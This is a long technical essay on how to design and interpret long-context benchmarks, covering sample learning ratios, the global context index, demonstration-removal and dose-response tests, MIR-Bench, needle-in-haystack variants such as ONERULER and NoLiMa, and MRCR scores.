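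The experiment supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. With blocks of 50, a demonstration can still draw on up to 199 others, and information can pass from block to block through the model's layers. More importantly, the test question can still combine evidence from all 500 demonstrations. The result shows that demonstrations have little need to draw directly on distant ones, but the answer could still depend on many demonstrations.

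Two other results don't fit a model that only looks up the nearest match. Accuracy was near zero when the blocks had fewer than ten demonstrations. Grouping the demonstrations by label lowered accuracy on CLINC150 by 25.7 points in a prompt with 1,169 of them. Even on a task where similar demonstrations account for most of the accuracy, the model seems to need differently labelled examples nearby to interpret each one.

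### Does choosing the demonstrations help?

Bertsch and colleagues also compared random demonstrations with ones that BM25 chose for each test question. On BANKING77, the chosen demonstrations outperformed random ones by 51.5 points when the prompt held one demonstration, but by only 4.9 points when it held 1,500.

A small set of similar examples could even beat a much larger random set. The original Llama 2 model has room for only about 100 BANKING77 demonstrations. It reached 92.4% when BM25 chose them, while a version with a longer window reached 88.0% with about 1,750 random ones. This is strong evidence that similar examples are enough for BANKING77, but it isn't quite the same test as keeping the closest 10% of a prompt, because BM25 could choose from all 10,003 training examples and so probably found closer matches than the random prompt contained.

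Baek, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models*, found even less benefit from choosing similar demonstrations. They tested two Gemini 1.5 models and Llama 3.1 70B on 18 datasets for translation, summarization, reasoning and classification. In their main comparison, which used 64 demonstrations, similar demonstrations were significantly better than random ones in only five of 54 cases, and three of those five were among the 15 classification cases. The advantage of similar demonstrations shrank as the number of demonstrations grew.

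This is compatible with models relying on similar demonstrations, as the removal experiments suggest, because a large random set already contains some of them. Of the 100 training examples closest to a given bank query, a random sample of 64 from the 10,003 contains 0.64 on average, and a sample of 1,500 contains 15. A model that only copied from its closest demonstrations would therefore gain less from having them chosen for it as the sample grew, but it would still do worse if those 15 were deleted from the prompt.

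Comparing chosen demonstrations with random ones shows whether selection helps enough to justify the effort. Random demonstrations have a practical advantage, because a developer can process one set once and reuse it for every query. Removing demonstrations from a fixed prompt shows what the model relies on. A benchmark designer needs this second result, because random demonstrations can work just as well as chosen ones even when a task doesn't require the whole prompt.

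This doesn't fully explain the low benefit at 64 demonstrations, where random samples should contain few close matches. Baek and colleagues attribute the difference from Bertsch and colleagues to the shorter context windows of the Llama 2 models, which limited the number of demonstrations, but that can't be the whole reason because Bertsch and colleagues still measured an advantage with 1,500. Baek and colleagues used stronger models, which may have needed less help, and most of their 18 datasets weren't classification tasks. Their translation and summarization results came from only three runs each, so the significance test could easily miss small differences.

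Another explanation, from Baek and colleagues, is that 64 demonstrations already cover most of the data. In almost all the datasets, the embeddings of 64 demonstrations enclosed more than 80% of the volume enclosed by the full dataset's embeddings. But volume depends on the outermost points, so a few widely spaced demonstrations can enclose a dataset without including a close match for most test questions.

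### Similar wording and similar method

The ratio depends on what BM25 treats as similar. One MATH problem asks how many pizzas with two different toppings someone can order from a choice of nine. BM25 ranks by shared words, so it would probably rank a problem about the price of a two-topping pizza above one about choosing two committee members from nine candidates, even though only the committee problem has the same solution. The committee problem would then stay in the prompt when the tester removes the "most similar" demonstrations.

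Choosing examples by embedding similarity doesn't always help. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) used an embedding model to find the training questions most and least similar to each test question. They put up to 128 of these in the prompt with their worked solutions and averaged the results of five models. On BANKING77, the most similar examples did better than the least similar. On geometry, number theory and questions about detective stories, the most similar examples did worse than both the least similar ones and an unselected set. Chung and colleagues argue that similar questions often call for different methods, so their solutions can mislead the model.

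They also tested whether the solutions matter. They kept every geometry question and its final answer but replaced each solution text with the one from the first demonstration. With 128 demonstrations, this lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 73.1% to 70.6%. The effect is small, but it suggests that the model learned something from the solution steps, which a ranking of the questions does not take into account.

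Geometry and number theory are both ASL tasks in ManyICLBench. A ratio near 1 on them may mean that a model uses all the demonstrations. It may equally mean that the model uses only the few that share a method with the test problem, most of which remain after the closest 10% by wording are removed. To distinguish these explanations, a designer could label each demonstration with its solution method and remove every one that shares the test problem's method.

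Similarity measures have the same weakness in robotics. *Similar Is Not Useful* (2026) examined pairs of tasks that share a scene but have different goals, with 40 demonstrations per pair. Only about half of the five demonstrations rated most similar belonged to the right task, which is what random choice would give.

Some benchmarks avoid classification. *MIR-Bench* gives a model many input-output pairs from an unknown function and asks for the output on a new input. This makes label lookup less useful, but some functions give similar outputs for similar inputs, so these tasks also need the removal test.

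BM25 causes a different problem at the bottom of the ranking. Many of the short bank queries score zero against a given test question, so which of them count as the "least similar 10%" is arbitrary. This does little harm, but the removal used for the ratio's numerator can be closer to random than the label "least similar" implies.

### Tasks with few labels

Removing 10% of the demonstrations affects tasks with many labels very differently from tasks with few. A 128,000-token prompt fits 5,386 BANKING77 demonstrations, or about 70 per label. Removing 10% of them, or 539, is enough to eliminate every demonstration of the correct label and of several of the labels closest to it.

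Suppose the same prompt holds a task with two labels, such as complaint or no complaint, and 2,693 demonstrations of each. Even if all 539 removed demonstrations have the correct label, 2,154 with that label remain, and many of these will be almost as close to the test question as the removed ones. A model that only copies the labels of the nearest demonstrations would therefore perform about as well as before. Its ratio would be near 1, and the task would look like an ASL task even though a handful of similar demonstrations was enough.

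TREC gives some idea of how much the number of labels matters, because the same questions come in a 6-label version and a 50-label version. With the largest number of demonstrations Bertsch and colleagues tested, choosing them with BM25 raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 0.8 points on the 6-label version and 6.8 points on the 50-label version. Part of this difference may be a ceiling effect, since the model already scored 94.4% on the 6-label version with random demonstrations. ManyICLBench uses the 50-label version, but the concern about having few labels does apply to its translation error task, which has only six possible answers.

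A designer can deal with this by removing more demonstrations. If the score stays the same after removing the closest 10% but drops after removing the closest 50%, similar demonstrations mattered, but there were many of them. The fair comparison at each step is to remove the same number at random.

### Low scores, guessing and the missing cutoff

A ratio is unreliable when the scores are low. ManyICLBench has at most 200 test questions per task, so scores of 4% and 3% differ by at most two questions, yet their ratio is 1.33, the same as for 40% and 30%. With 200 questions, the standard error is about 3.5 points for a score of 50%, or 7% of the score, and about 1.2 points for a score of 3%, or 40% of the score. Zou and colleagues ran each experiment with three random seeds, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

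The made-up example above shows a related weakness. On the labelling task, the gap between the two scores is 10 points at both 1,000 and 64,000 tokens, but the ratio falls from 1.33 to 1.14 because both scores are higher in the longer prompt. The average ratio therefore gives extra weight to short prompts, which is a drawback in a long-context benchmark. Reporting the difference in points at each length alongside the average ratio solves this.

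Guessing pulls the ratio towards 1. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that only guesses gets 25%. If another model scores 35% without the dissimilar demonstrations and 30% without the similar ones, the ratio is 1.17. But those scores are 10 and 5 points above guessing, which is a ratio of 2.

Some scoring rules give nearly the same score whichever demonstrations are used. ManyICLBench scores summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference summary's word sequence a model reproduces. When Baek and colleagues compared random selection with three recent selection methods on summarization, all four ROUGE-L scores were between 0.305 and 0.313. A ratio near 1 for XLSUM may therefore reflect the scoring rule more than how models use the articles.

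Zou and colleagues don't give a cutoff between the two groups. They describe ratios as high or close to 1 in the paper, and only as high or low on their conference poster. Their own results may have been clear enough to sort by eye, but someone who measures a ratio of 1.06 on a new task can't tell which group the task belongs to.

It's better to set a margin in advance and calculate a confidence interval by resampling the test questions. With a 5% margin, for example, a task depends on similar demonstrations if the whole interval is above 1.05, shows no meaningful dependence if the interval lies between 0.95 and 1.05, and is otherwise undecided. The 5% is arbitrary, but the undecided category matters because a noisy measurement around 1 isn't evidence that a model uses every demonstration.

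### A set of prompts that answers the question

The ratio takes two prompts per test question at each length. A few more make the result much easier to interpret:

| Compare this prompt | With this one | To find out |
|---|---|---|
| Closest 10% removed | Random 10% removed | Whether similar demonstrations matter more than average ones |
| Closest 10% only | All demonstrations | Whether similar demonstrations are enough |
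| Closest 10% only | Random 10% only | Whether any small set would do |
| Closest 10% plus unrelated text, at full length | Closest 10% only | How much the model gains from a shorter prompt |

The third comparison is easy to leave out. If a random 10% of the demonstrations works as well as the closest 10%, and both match the full set, the task needs neither similar demonstrations nor all of them. A designer who ran only the second comparison would wrongly class it as an SSL task.

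## Telling use of all examples from use of none

A sample learning ratio near 1 is ambiguous because a model can get it either by learning a little from every demonstration or by ignoring all of them.

Models probably don't use most of the demonstrations in ARC-Challenge, the set of school science questions in ManyICLBench. In one demonstration, the question is what only living things have, and the answer is cells. A model that learned this in training gets little from the demonstration except the answer format.

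### New demonstrations and repeated ones

Zou and colleagues introduced the *global context index* to separate the two cases. They start with about 1,000 tokens of demonstrations and lengthen the prompt in two ways, by adding new demonstrations or by repeating the ones already there. The two prompts are equally long, but the second contains nothing new. The index is the average share of the score that repetition costs, over six lengths from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens:

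$$\text{Index}=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{l=2\text{k}}^{64\text{k}}\left(1-\frac{\text{score}_{\text{repeated}}^{(l)}}{\text{score}_{\text{new}}^{(l)}}\right)$$

With made-up scores, the calculation looks like this:

| Score (%) at each prompt length | 2k | 4k | 8k | 16k | 32k | 64k | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, new demonstrations | 52 | 54 | 56 | 58 | 60 | 60 | |
| Math, repeated demonstrations | 50 | 50 | 50 | 49 | 48 | 48 | |
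| Share lost | 3.8% | 7.4% | 10.7% | 15.5% | 20.0% | 20.0% | **12.9%** |
| Science, new demonstrations | 90 | 91 | 90 | 90 | 91 | 90 | |
| Science, repeated demonstrations | 90 | 90 | 91 | 90 | 90 | 91 | |
| Share lost | 0% | 1.1% | −1.1% | 0% | 1.1% | −1.1% | **0.0%** |

Zou and colleagues measured the index on Llama-3.1-70B. Repetition made no difference on ARC-Challenge or word sorting, so they dropped both from the 11 ASL tasks and called the other nine *strong ASL* tasks. The nine are the four MATH subjects, GSM8K (grade-school word problems), bracket closing, translation errors, GPQA with explanations, and news summaries.

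Dropping the two tasks lowered Llama-3.1-70B's average score at 16,000 tokens from 56.4% on all 11 tasks to 49.6% on the remaining nine. If every task counts equally, the model must have averaged about 87% on the two dropped tasks, and about 88% on them with only 1,000 tokens of demonstrations.

On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, new demonstrations helped when they included explanations but not when they gave only the answers. Zou and colleagues suspect that the questions are too hard for a model to learn from answers alone. An index of zero can therefore mean that a task is too easy to need demonstrations or too hard to learn from them.

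### Reading the ratio and the index together

| | Index near 0 | Index clearly positive |
|---|---|---|
| SLR clearly above 1 | The model relies on similar demonstrations, and the first 1,000 tokens already supply them. The task doesn't need a long prompt. | The model relies on similar demonstrations, and a longer prompt supplies more of them. The task tests many-shot retrieval. |
| SLR near 1 | There is no evidence that the model learns from the added demonstrations. The task is unsuitable for testing integration in this model. | New demonstrations help, and the ones with similar wording aren't special. The task is a candidate for testing integration. |

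Zou and colleagues applied the index to tasks with a ratio near 1, so the top row is a prediction. BANKING77 would almost certainly be in the top right cell, because a 1,000-token prompt is too short to show all its labels. Without the ratio, a positive index would make it look like an integration task.

A model in the bottom left cell may still have learned something from the first 1,000 tokens. To find out, a designer also has to run the test questions with no demonstrations.

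### When repetition itself changes the score

The index treats repeated demonstrations as neutral filler. Suppose a model learns nothing from new demonstrations and scores 50% at every length, but repeated demonstrations confuse it and lower its score to 45%. The index is then 10%, which makes the task look like a strong ASL task.

Repetition can bias a model's answers. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) reports that models leaned further towards option D as the number of multiple-choice demonstrations with reordered answers grew. A GPQA demonstration with an explanation averages 367 tokens, so a 1,000-token prompt holds two or three. If the answer to two of them is D, repeating the prompt to fill 64,000 tokens shows the model D as the answer more than 100 times.

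Repetition can also help, which lowers the index. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) found that when models answered without reasoning first, repeating the whole prompt, including the question, improved results in 47 of 70 tests and harmed none. Models usually process each token using only the tokens before it, so repeating the prompt lets every token in the second copy use the entire first copy. *Refract ICL* (2025) describes a method that repeats difficult demonstrations in long prompts.

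In other studies, repeating examples had a small effect or one that varied by task. In *From Compression to Expression* (2025), accuracy rose with new demonstrations but stayed about the same with repeated ones, which fits the assumption behind the index. *VL-ICL Bench* (2024), which uses images as well as text, found that repeating a single example helped a model learn new names for pictures but did not consistently help on other tasks.

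A designer can address this by reporting the 1,000-token score beside the other two. If the score with new demonstrations is higher than the 1,000-token score, the model gained from them, regardless of how repetition affects the score. If it is no higher, the index is positive only because repetition lowered the score, unless the new demonstrations helped and the longer prompt cancelled out the gain.

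The "new" prompts aren't always entirely new, because Zou and colleagues reuse demonstrations when a dataset runs out. GPQA has 448 questions. If 200 are for testing, at most 248 are left, but a 64,000-token prompt has room for about 290 demonstrations without explanations. Reusing demonstrations slightly lowers the index for the version of the task without explanations.

### One model's result may not apply to another

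Zou and colleagues chose Llama-3.1-70B because it made the best use of extra demonstrations among the models they had tested. That choice makes sense for finding out whether more demonstrations can improve performance on a task, but it gives little evidence about whether they help other models.

Chung and colleagues found that the effect of adding demonstrations differed greatly between models on math problems with worked solutions. Llama 3.3 70B got worse, while QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which write out their reasoning before answering, got better. On geometry, Qwen3-14B improved from 66.2% with 16 demonstrations to 73.1% with 128, while GPT-5.2 went from 76.0% to 75.8%.

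Geometry is a strong ASL task by Llama-3.1-70B's index, but GPT-5.2 apparently did not benefit from another 112 demonstrations. As models improve, more tasks may come to resemble ARC-Challenge, so a designer has to remeasure the index for new models. Saying that a model benefits from many demonstrations on a task is also safer than saying that the task requires them.

### Measuring how many demonstrations matter

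A positive index shows that variety helps, but not that a model needs every demonstration. With the XLSUM news summaries, a 1,000-token prompt fits one or two articles and a 64,000-token prompt fits about 110, so the index compares one or two articles, repeated dozens of times, with about 110 different ones. It could be positive even if five articles were enough.

A dose-response test would answer this better. Medical researchers give patients different doses of a drug to see how the effect changes, and a benchmark designer can do the same with demonstrations:

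1. Start with the full prompt, for example 400 demonstrations in 64,000 tokens.
2. Draw random subsets of several sizes, with about ten draws per size.
3. Run the same test questions with each subset and average the scores for each size.
4. Find the smallest size that comes within a margin, set in advance, of the full prompt's score.

Here are made-up results for two tasks. Assume that prompt length has no effect of its own and that repeated demonstrations always score 50%.

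| Demonstrations in the subset | 6 | 12 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A, score (%) | 50 | 57 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 15.9% |
| Task B, score (%) | 50 | 52 | 54 | 57 | 61 | 66 | 71 | 15.9% |

Although the two tasks have the same global context index, only task B is a reasonable test of whether a model uses most of a long prompt. On task A, 25 random demonstrations, about 6% of the prompt, are enough to score within two points of the full prompt. On task B, even half the prompt scores five points below the full prompt.

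The designer has to read the curve together with the sample learning ratio. BANKING77's curve would also rise, because a random half of the demonstrations contains only about half of the close matches. Length often affects real models too, so the designer should run the small subsets again, padded to the full length with unrelated text.

Even task B doesn't need every demonstration. Going from 200 to 400 demonstrations adds five points, an average of 0.025 points per demonstration, while one question in a 200-question test is worth half a point. No test of practical size could detect the loss of one demonstration, so "all-sample learning" can mean at most that a large share of the demonstrations contributes.

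The smallest subset should be very small. *How Many Demonstrations Do You Need for In-context Learning?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found no significant loss on common reasoning tasks with one random demonstration instead of several. For most test questions, most of the available demonstrations led to the right answer. If scores vary widely between draws of 25 demonstrations, the choice of demonstrations matters as well as the number.

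### Why ASL scores fall in the longest prompts

ManyICLBench's main result is that many models get worse on ASL tasks beyond 16,000 tokens, while performance on SSL tasks tends to decline only after 32,000. These are the average scores of two of its models:

| Average score (%) | 1k | 16k | 64k | 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, SSL tasks | 38.8 | 73.1 | 78.5 | 65.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, ASL tasks | 53.3 | 56.4 | 54.4 | 18.6 |
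| Qwen2-72B, SSL tasks | 36.4 | 73.4 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| Qwen2-72B, ASL tasks | 48.0 | 51.0 | 48.0 | 48.2 |

With 16 times as many demonstrations, Llama-3.1-70B gained 34.4 points on the SSL tasks but only 3.1 on the ASL tasks, and 4.1 on the nine strong ASL tasks. Most of its ASL score therefore reflects what it could already do with a few demonstrations.

A developer could exploit this by deleting everything after the first 1,000 tokens of demonstrations. Llama-3.1-70B would then score 53.3% at every nominal length. At 128,000 tokens, that would beat Qwen2-72B, whose score stays close to what it gets from 1,000 tokens. Zou and colleagues ask whether the Qwen2 models use the extra demonstrations or ignore them.

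A model that merely ignored the extra demonstrations would have stayed near 53% instead of dropping to 18.6%. In the error analysis, Llama-3.1-70B often repeated itself at 128,000 tokens. Asked which step of an 11-step circle someone reaches after 139 steps, it wrote "139 - 1 or 139 - 2 or 139 - 3" and so on without finishing. On a pizza problem, it calculated the number of ways to choose two toppings from nine as 42 instead of 36, then doubled it to 84. It had solved both problems at 16,000 tokens. Its news summaries also grew longer than the single sentence requested and often included details that weren't in the reference summary.

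Choosing two toppings from nine doesn't require information from hundreds of demonstrations. These errors look like a general decline in performance on long prompts rather than a failure to combine examples. The SSL score also fell by 12.9 points at 128,000 tokens. Scores on the ASL tasks may have fallen further because many of those tasks require a worked solution, and a model that gets stuck in loops has more chances to go wrong in a long answer than in a label.

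Zou and colleagues still have a reasonable case for counting the decline. They argue that a model with robust long-context abilities should do no worse when it gets more demonstrations, even if it saw the test data in training. Qwen2-72B's stable scores show that the prompts don't make the tasks impossible. Mistral Nemo's scores also support their case, because the model could still benefit from a longer prompt. Between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, its SSL score rose from 58.0% to 65.4% while its ASL score fell from 39.0% to 33.1%.

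Zou and colleagues also checked whether the artificial tasks behave like the practical ones. For Llama-3.1-70B, scores on all the ASL tasks except word sorting rose and fell together, and they conclude that poor ASL performance is a fair indicator of real-world limitations. This is good evidence that the decline matters to users, but a general decline would also make scores on math, bracket closing and summarization fall together. They attribute Llama's drop to its fine-tuning data, in which the long examples averaged only about 38,000 tokens, and that explanation would apply to any task at 128,000 tokens.

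The index stops at 64,000 tokens, just before Llama-3.1-70B's score collapses. Running the repeated demonstrations at 128,000 tokens would help settle the question. That prompt would only repeat the original 1,000 tokens, so if the score collapsed there too, failed integration could not be the explanation.

### Functions that take many examples to work out

Newer benchmarks try to make a large number of examples matter from the start. One approach is to label tasks by how much of the context they are meant to require. *GoLongRL* (2026), which covers training on long-context tasks, labels one kind of rule induction as needing the full context and another, based on examples in a specified section, as needing part of it. The label doesn't guarantee that a model needs the full context, because if a text follows the same formatting convention on every page, one page may be enough to learn it.

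*MIR-Bench*, published at NeurIPS 2025, instead measured which problems benefited from more examples. It took functions from introductory programming exercises and used GPT-4o to write programs that generate inputs for them. Running each function on its inputs gave 20,000 input-output pairs and ten test questions. Each prompt holds 4 to 2,048 of these pairs. The full set has 693 functions and 6,930 questions. The best of 15 models, o1-mini, got less than 70% right.

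Many functions, such as adding two numbers, are obvious after a few examples. The designers therefore measured how much five models gained from more pairs. With acc(*n*) as the average accuracy with *n* pairs, the gain is

$$D=\tfrac12\left[\tfrac{\text{acc}(64)+\text{acc}(128)}{2}-\tfrac{\text{acc}(16)+\text{acc}(32)}{2}\right]+\tfrac12\left[\tfrac{\text{acc}(32)+\text{acc}(64)+\text{acc}(128)}{3}-\tfrac{\text{acc}(4)+\text{acc}(8)+\text{acc}(16)}{3}\right]$$

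If accuracy is 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 60% and 70% with 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 pairs, *D* is 33 points. For simple addition, *D* would be close to zero. The designers then predicted *D* from features such as the function's difficulty and the length of its code, and put the 300 functions with the highest predicted *D* in a core set. They used predictions instead of measured values to avoid tailoring the set to the five models, so some functions in the core set may not benefit much from more examples.

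Even on the core set, accuracy stopped improving early:

| Accuracy on the core set (%) | 16 pairs | 64 pairs | 256 pairs | 1,024 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.6 | 61.9 | 62.2 | 56.3 |
| GPT-4o | 51.8 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 55.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 49.8 | 55.0 | 55.0 | 53.1 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 36.3 | 40.2 | 35.0 | 25.4 |

These models date from 2024, and stronger ones may make better use of 1,024 pairs. But *D* only goes up to 128 pairs, so the selection doesn't show that the functions need more than that. A flat curve can mean either that 64 pairs contain all there is to learn or that the model can't use the rest.

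A repetition experiment partly addresses this. Researchers gave five models 16 different example pairs and lengthened the prompt either by repeating all 16 equally or by repeating one and including the other 15 only once. Those 15 are harder to find in the second prompt, but accuracy was generally no lower than with equal repetition. Adding new pairs gave higher accuracy than either kind of repetition, and the advantage grew at first but shrank beyond 512 pairs. The researchers concluded that the models could find the useful pairs but were distracted by the number of different ones.

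Other results suggest that the models didn't need every pair. With 64 pairs, accuracy dropped only slightly when fewer than one in eight had a wrong output, and it remained decent even when 48 did, leaving only 16 correct pairs.

### Whether models learn from the worked solutions

Chung and colleagues looked at what models take from demonstrations that include solution steps. When they replaced every geometry solution with the text of the first one, Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell with 128 demonstrations but not with 16.

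| Geometry accuracy (%) | 16 demonstrations | 128 demonstrations | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, matching solutions | 57.6 | 67.0 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, same solution everywhere | 57.6 | 65.8 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, matching solutions | 66.2 | 73.1 | 6.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, same solution everywhere | 67.0 | 70.6 | 3.6 |

Chung and colleagues take this as direct evidence that models learn procedures from the solutions once there are enough of them. The effect is in the direction they would predict, but it amounts to only six of the 479 test questions for Qwen3-8B and 12 for Qwen3-14B. About 87% of Qwen3-8B's gain and half of Qwen3-14B's remained when the solutions no longer matched the questions. The remaining gain must come from something else, perhaps the additional questions and final answers. The global context index can't separate these causes, because repeating a demonstration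 repeats all of its parts.

Demonstrations can even help when their answers are wrong. With 16 correct solutions from the dataset, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 23.6% on geometry. With 16 of its own solutions, all ending in a wrong answer, it averaged 35.6%. Chung and colleagues suggest that models follow solutions in their own style more easily. An improvement from demonstrations therefore doesn't prove that the model learned correct mathematics from them.

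The order of the demonstrations also matters. Chung and colleagues developed a method that orders them so that the topic, as measured by embeddings, changes gradually. With 16 geometry demonstrations, this raised GPT-5.2's score from 76.0% to 81.2%, although 128 demonstrations in the original order had brought no gain.

They also report that the spread in scores across random orders grows with the number of demonstrations on reasoning tasks but shrinks on classification tasks. The evidence for growth is mixed, because when they repeated the measurement with new demonstrations, Qwen3-14B's standard deviation on number theory was 0.9 points with 16 demonstrations and 0.8 with 128. Still, a dose-response test with worked solutions should use several random orders for each subset, because a five-point difference between two subsets could come from the order alone.

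## Building tests of finding the relevant passage

A clean retrieval test varies how hard the evidence is to find and keeps everything else the same. For the question about customer 37's order, the procedure is:

1. Write one message that contains the answer, and make the answer something no model could know from training. Keep the wording identical in every prompt.
2. Choose distractors that resemble this message but don't answer the question.
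3. Lengthen the prompt by adding distractors only.
4. At each length, put the message at several depths.
5. Ask for something the message states outright, so that the model has nothing left to work out once it has found it.

### Needles that stand out

*One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) points out that a needle is easier to retrieve when it has nothing to do with the text around it. A sentence about a customer's order stands out in the middle of a novel, whatever the question is.

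RULER, a 2024 benchmark, made needle tests harder mainly by adding needles. *One ruler to measure them all* (Kim, Russell and colleagues, 2025) adapted RULER's tasks to 26 languages as ONERULER. In ONERULER, each needle is a sentence giving the "special magic number" for a word, and the haystack is a book.

| Variant | Needles in the book | What the model has to return | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
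| Single | One | Its number | Answering "none" |
| Multi-key | Four, for different words | The number for one word | Returning a distractor's number |
| Multi-value | Four, for the same word | All four numbers | Missing at least one |
| Multi-query | Four, for different words | The numbers for two words | Returning only one |
| None | Four, all for other words | "None" | Returning a distractor's number |

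The extra needles add some difficulty, but all four still stand out from the book. A model that picks out every sentence about magic numbers has only four to choose from, whether the prompt has 8,000 tokens or 128,000.

Two other RULER tasks take their distractors from the same source as the evidence. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) ran both on 11 models. In the first, a Wikipedia passage that answers the question sits among many other Wikipedia passages, and a longer prompt contains more of them. GPT-4.1 had the highest score, 88%.

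The second task breaks the fifth rule. One question asks for the address of the pub whose landlord is Mick Carter, a character in a British soap opera. One passage names the pub and another gives its address, so the model has to search twice. Every model scored lower on this task, and GPT-4.1 got 70%. The questions come from a different dataset, so the second search may not explain the whole gap. Both tasks also use public facts, so a model may be able to answer from its training without finding the passage.

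A natural haystack can also contain text that a model mistakes for the answer. When Kim and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 7B for a magic number in German, it answered 1600, the altitude in metres of a place in the novel used as the haystack. A designer therefore has to search the distractors for anything that could pass as an answer.

### Questions that share no words with the needle

A model can find the message from customer 37 by matching the number 37, which also appears in the question. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes this kind of overlap. One of its needles says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. To see that the sentence is relevant, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. A harder version asks which character has been to the state of Saxony.

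In the basic needle test, about 90% of the question's words also appear in the relevant text, compared with about 7% in NoLiMa. Modarressi and colleagues built NoLiMa's haystacks from book passages, removing text that was too close to the questions or suggested another answer. They put each needle at 26 depths.

Modarressi and colleagues also measured a base score on prompts of up to 1,000 tokens. GPT-4o's was 99.3%, which shows that it knew where the opera house was. At 32,000 tokens it scored 69.7%, and most of the other models fell below half their base score. The pass mark was 85% of the base score, which gave GPT-4o an effective length of 8,000 tokens. That length dropped to 1,000 tokens when they added a distractor that contained the question's keyword but not the answer.

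The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the design still works. It remains a retrieval test because one sentence is enough to answer the question. The inference about Dresden is part of recognizing that sentence, and the base score measures whether the model can make that inference.

When a story has only a few characters, a model can sometimes guess the right name. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adapted NoLiMa so that models must cite the needle as well as answer the question. A right name with the wrong citation suggests a guess. Another version adds a second needle that contradicts world knowledge, which makes it harder for a model to rely on what it learned in training.

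### Length and position

Two models can need very different numbers of tokens for the same text. Kim and colleagues found that one Tamil document took 42,124 tokens with Gemini's tokenizer and 103,990 with Qwen's. A test can therefore give both models the same text in prompts of different lengths, or the same number of tokens, which leaves one model with more text to search. Kim and colleagues used equal token counts for their main results, then repeated the tests with equal texts and found that the ranking of models hardly changed. Equal texts are the more natural choice for a retrieval test because they keep the distractors the same, but a report should also give the token counts.

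*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* uses 15 lengths from 10,000 to 1 million characters, with three random haystacks for each. Each prompt contains one needle, placed at the start, a third of the way down, two thirds of the way down or at the end. That makes 180 prompts per needle, so a full grid quickly gets expensive to run.

Keeping the needle at the same relative depth also moves it farther from the end as the prompt grows. A needle a third of the way down is about 6,700 characters from the end of the shortest prompt and 670,000 from the end of the longest. If accuracy falls, the cause could be either the number of distractors or the distance to the question. A designer can separate the two by adding a series of prompts in which the needle stays a fixed distance from the end and text is added only before it.

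### Near misses and counting in MRCR

OpenAI-MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) tests whether a model can find one passage among similar ones. The prompt is a long artificial conversation in which a user repeatedly asks for pieces of writing. Two, four or eight of the requests are identical, such as requests for a poem about tapirs. Others are similar, such as requests for a short story about tapirs or a poem about frogs. The model has to reproduce the reply to one of the identical requests, such as the third poem about tapirs.

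According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, GPT-4.1 found a single needle at every position in prompts of up to 1 million tokens. But when the prompt contained two identical requests, it scored 57.2% at 128,000 tokens and 46.3% at 1 million.

Asking for the third poem adds counting to the search. The model also has to find the first two and exclude near misses. If it overlooks the second poem, it will return the fourth instead of the third.

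Suppose a model notices each matching request 98% of the time and never counts a near miss. It fails if it overlooks the requested poem or any earlier one, so it would get the first poem right 98% of the time and the eighth 85%. If the question asks for each position equally often, the model's average score is 97% with two needles, 95% with four and 91% with eight, even though it recognizes each request equally well in all three versions.

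MRCR still belongs with the retrieval tasks, because the answer depends on at most eight requests and one reply, however long the conversation is. But its score shouldn't be averaged with single-needle scores. To test whether a model can find the target among similar requests without having to count them, a designer can make the target unique, for example by making it the only request for a poem about tapirs for a sister's birthday.

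The score also depends on abilities other than finding the passage. As Mai and Attia describe it, a response scores zero unless it includes a random string of characters given in the question. Otherwise, the score is the similarity between the response and the correct text. A model that copies the right poem but omits the string therefore scores zero, while one that includes the string but copies the wrong poem can get partial credit for phrases the two poems share. A designer could also record which of the eight poems the response resembles most, which would measure selection accuracy. The guessing rate would be 12.5% for eight needles and 50% for two.

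Scores are comparable only within one version of the test. GPT-4.1 scored 21.4% in Mai and Attia's run, which used prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. OpenAI reported 57.2% for two needles at that length. Mai and Attia's sample prompt asks for the sixth riddle about cars, so it can't come from the two-needle version. They also warn that Google reported results on an internal version that outside researchers couldn't use.

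### Current scores on MRCR

By September 2026 the eight-needle version had become easy for the best model with published results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives these scores on the second version of the dataset:

| Eight-needle MRCR v2 | 256,000–512,000 tokens | 512,000–1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% |

The table includes Claude and Gemini models but leaves their MRCR cells blank, so it doesn't show how the laboratories compare on this test. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 17.7 points lower on the longer prompts with the same number of needles, which suggests that length still made the search harder for that model. GPT-6 Astra already scores near the maximum, so the test can show almost no further improvement.

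Each score is the model's best across all reasoning-effort settings. At high effort, a model can reason at length before it answers, and may list the matching requests one by one. A model that has to answer immediately could do much worse.

### When the needle may not exist

Unlike earlier needle tests, ONERULER includes a sentence instructing the model to answer "none" if the requested number does not exist. In the single-needle task, the number always exists, so this sentence changes neither the evidence nor the correct answer.

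Even so, the sentence offering a "none" option lowered accuracy by 32% at 128,000 tokens. Kim and colleagues describe this as an aggregate result in their text, but attribute it to o3-mini on the English prompts in the chart's title. They report that several models, especially o3-mini, often answered "none" when the needle was there. They suspect that the sentence made models overly cautious, or that the models had trained on needle tests without a "none" option.

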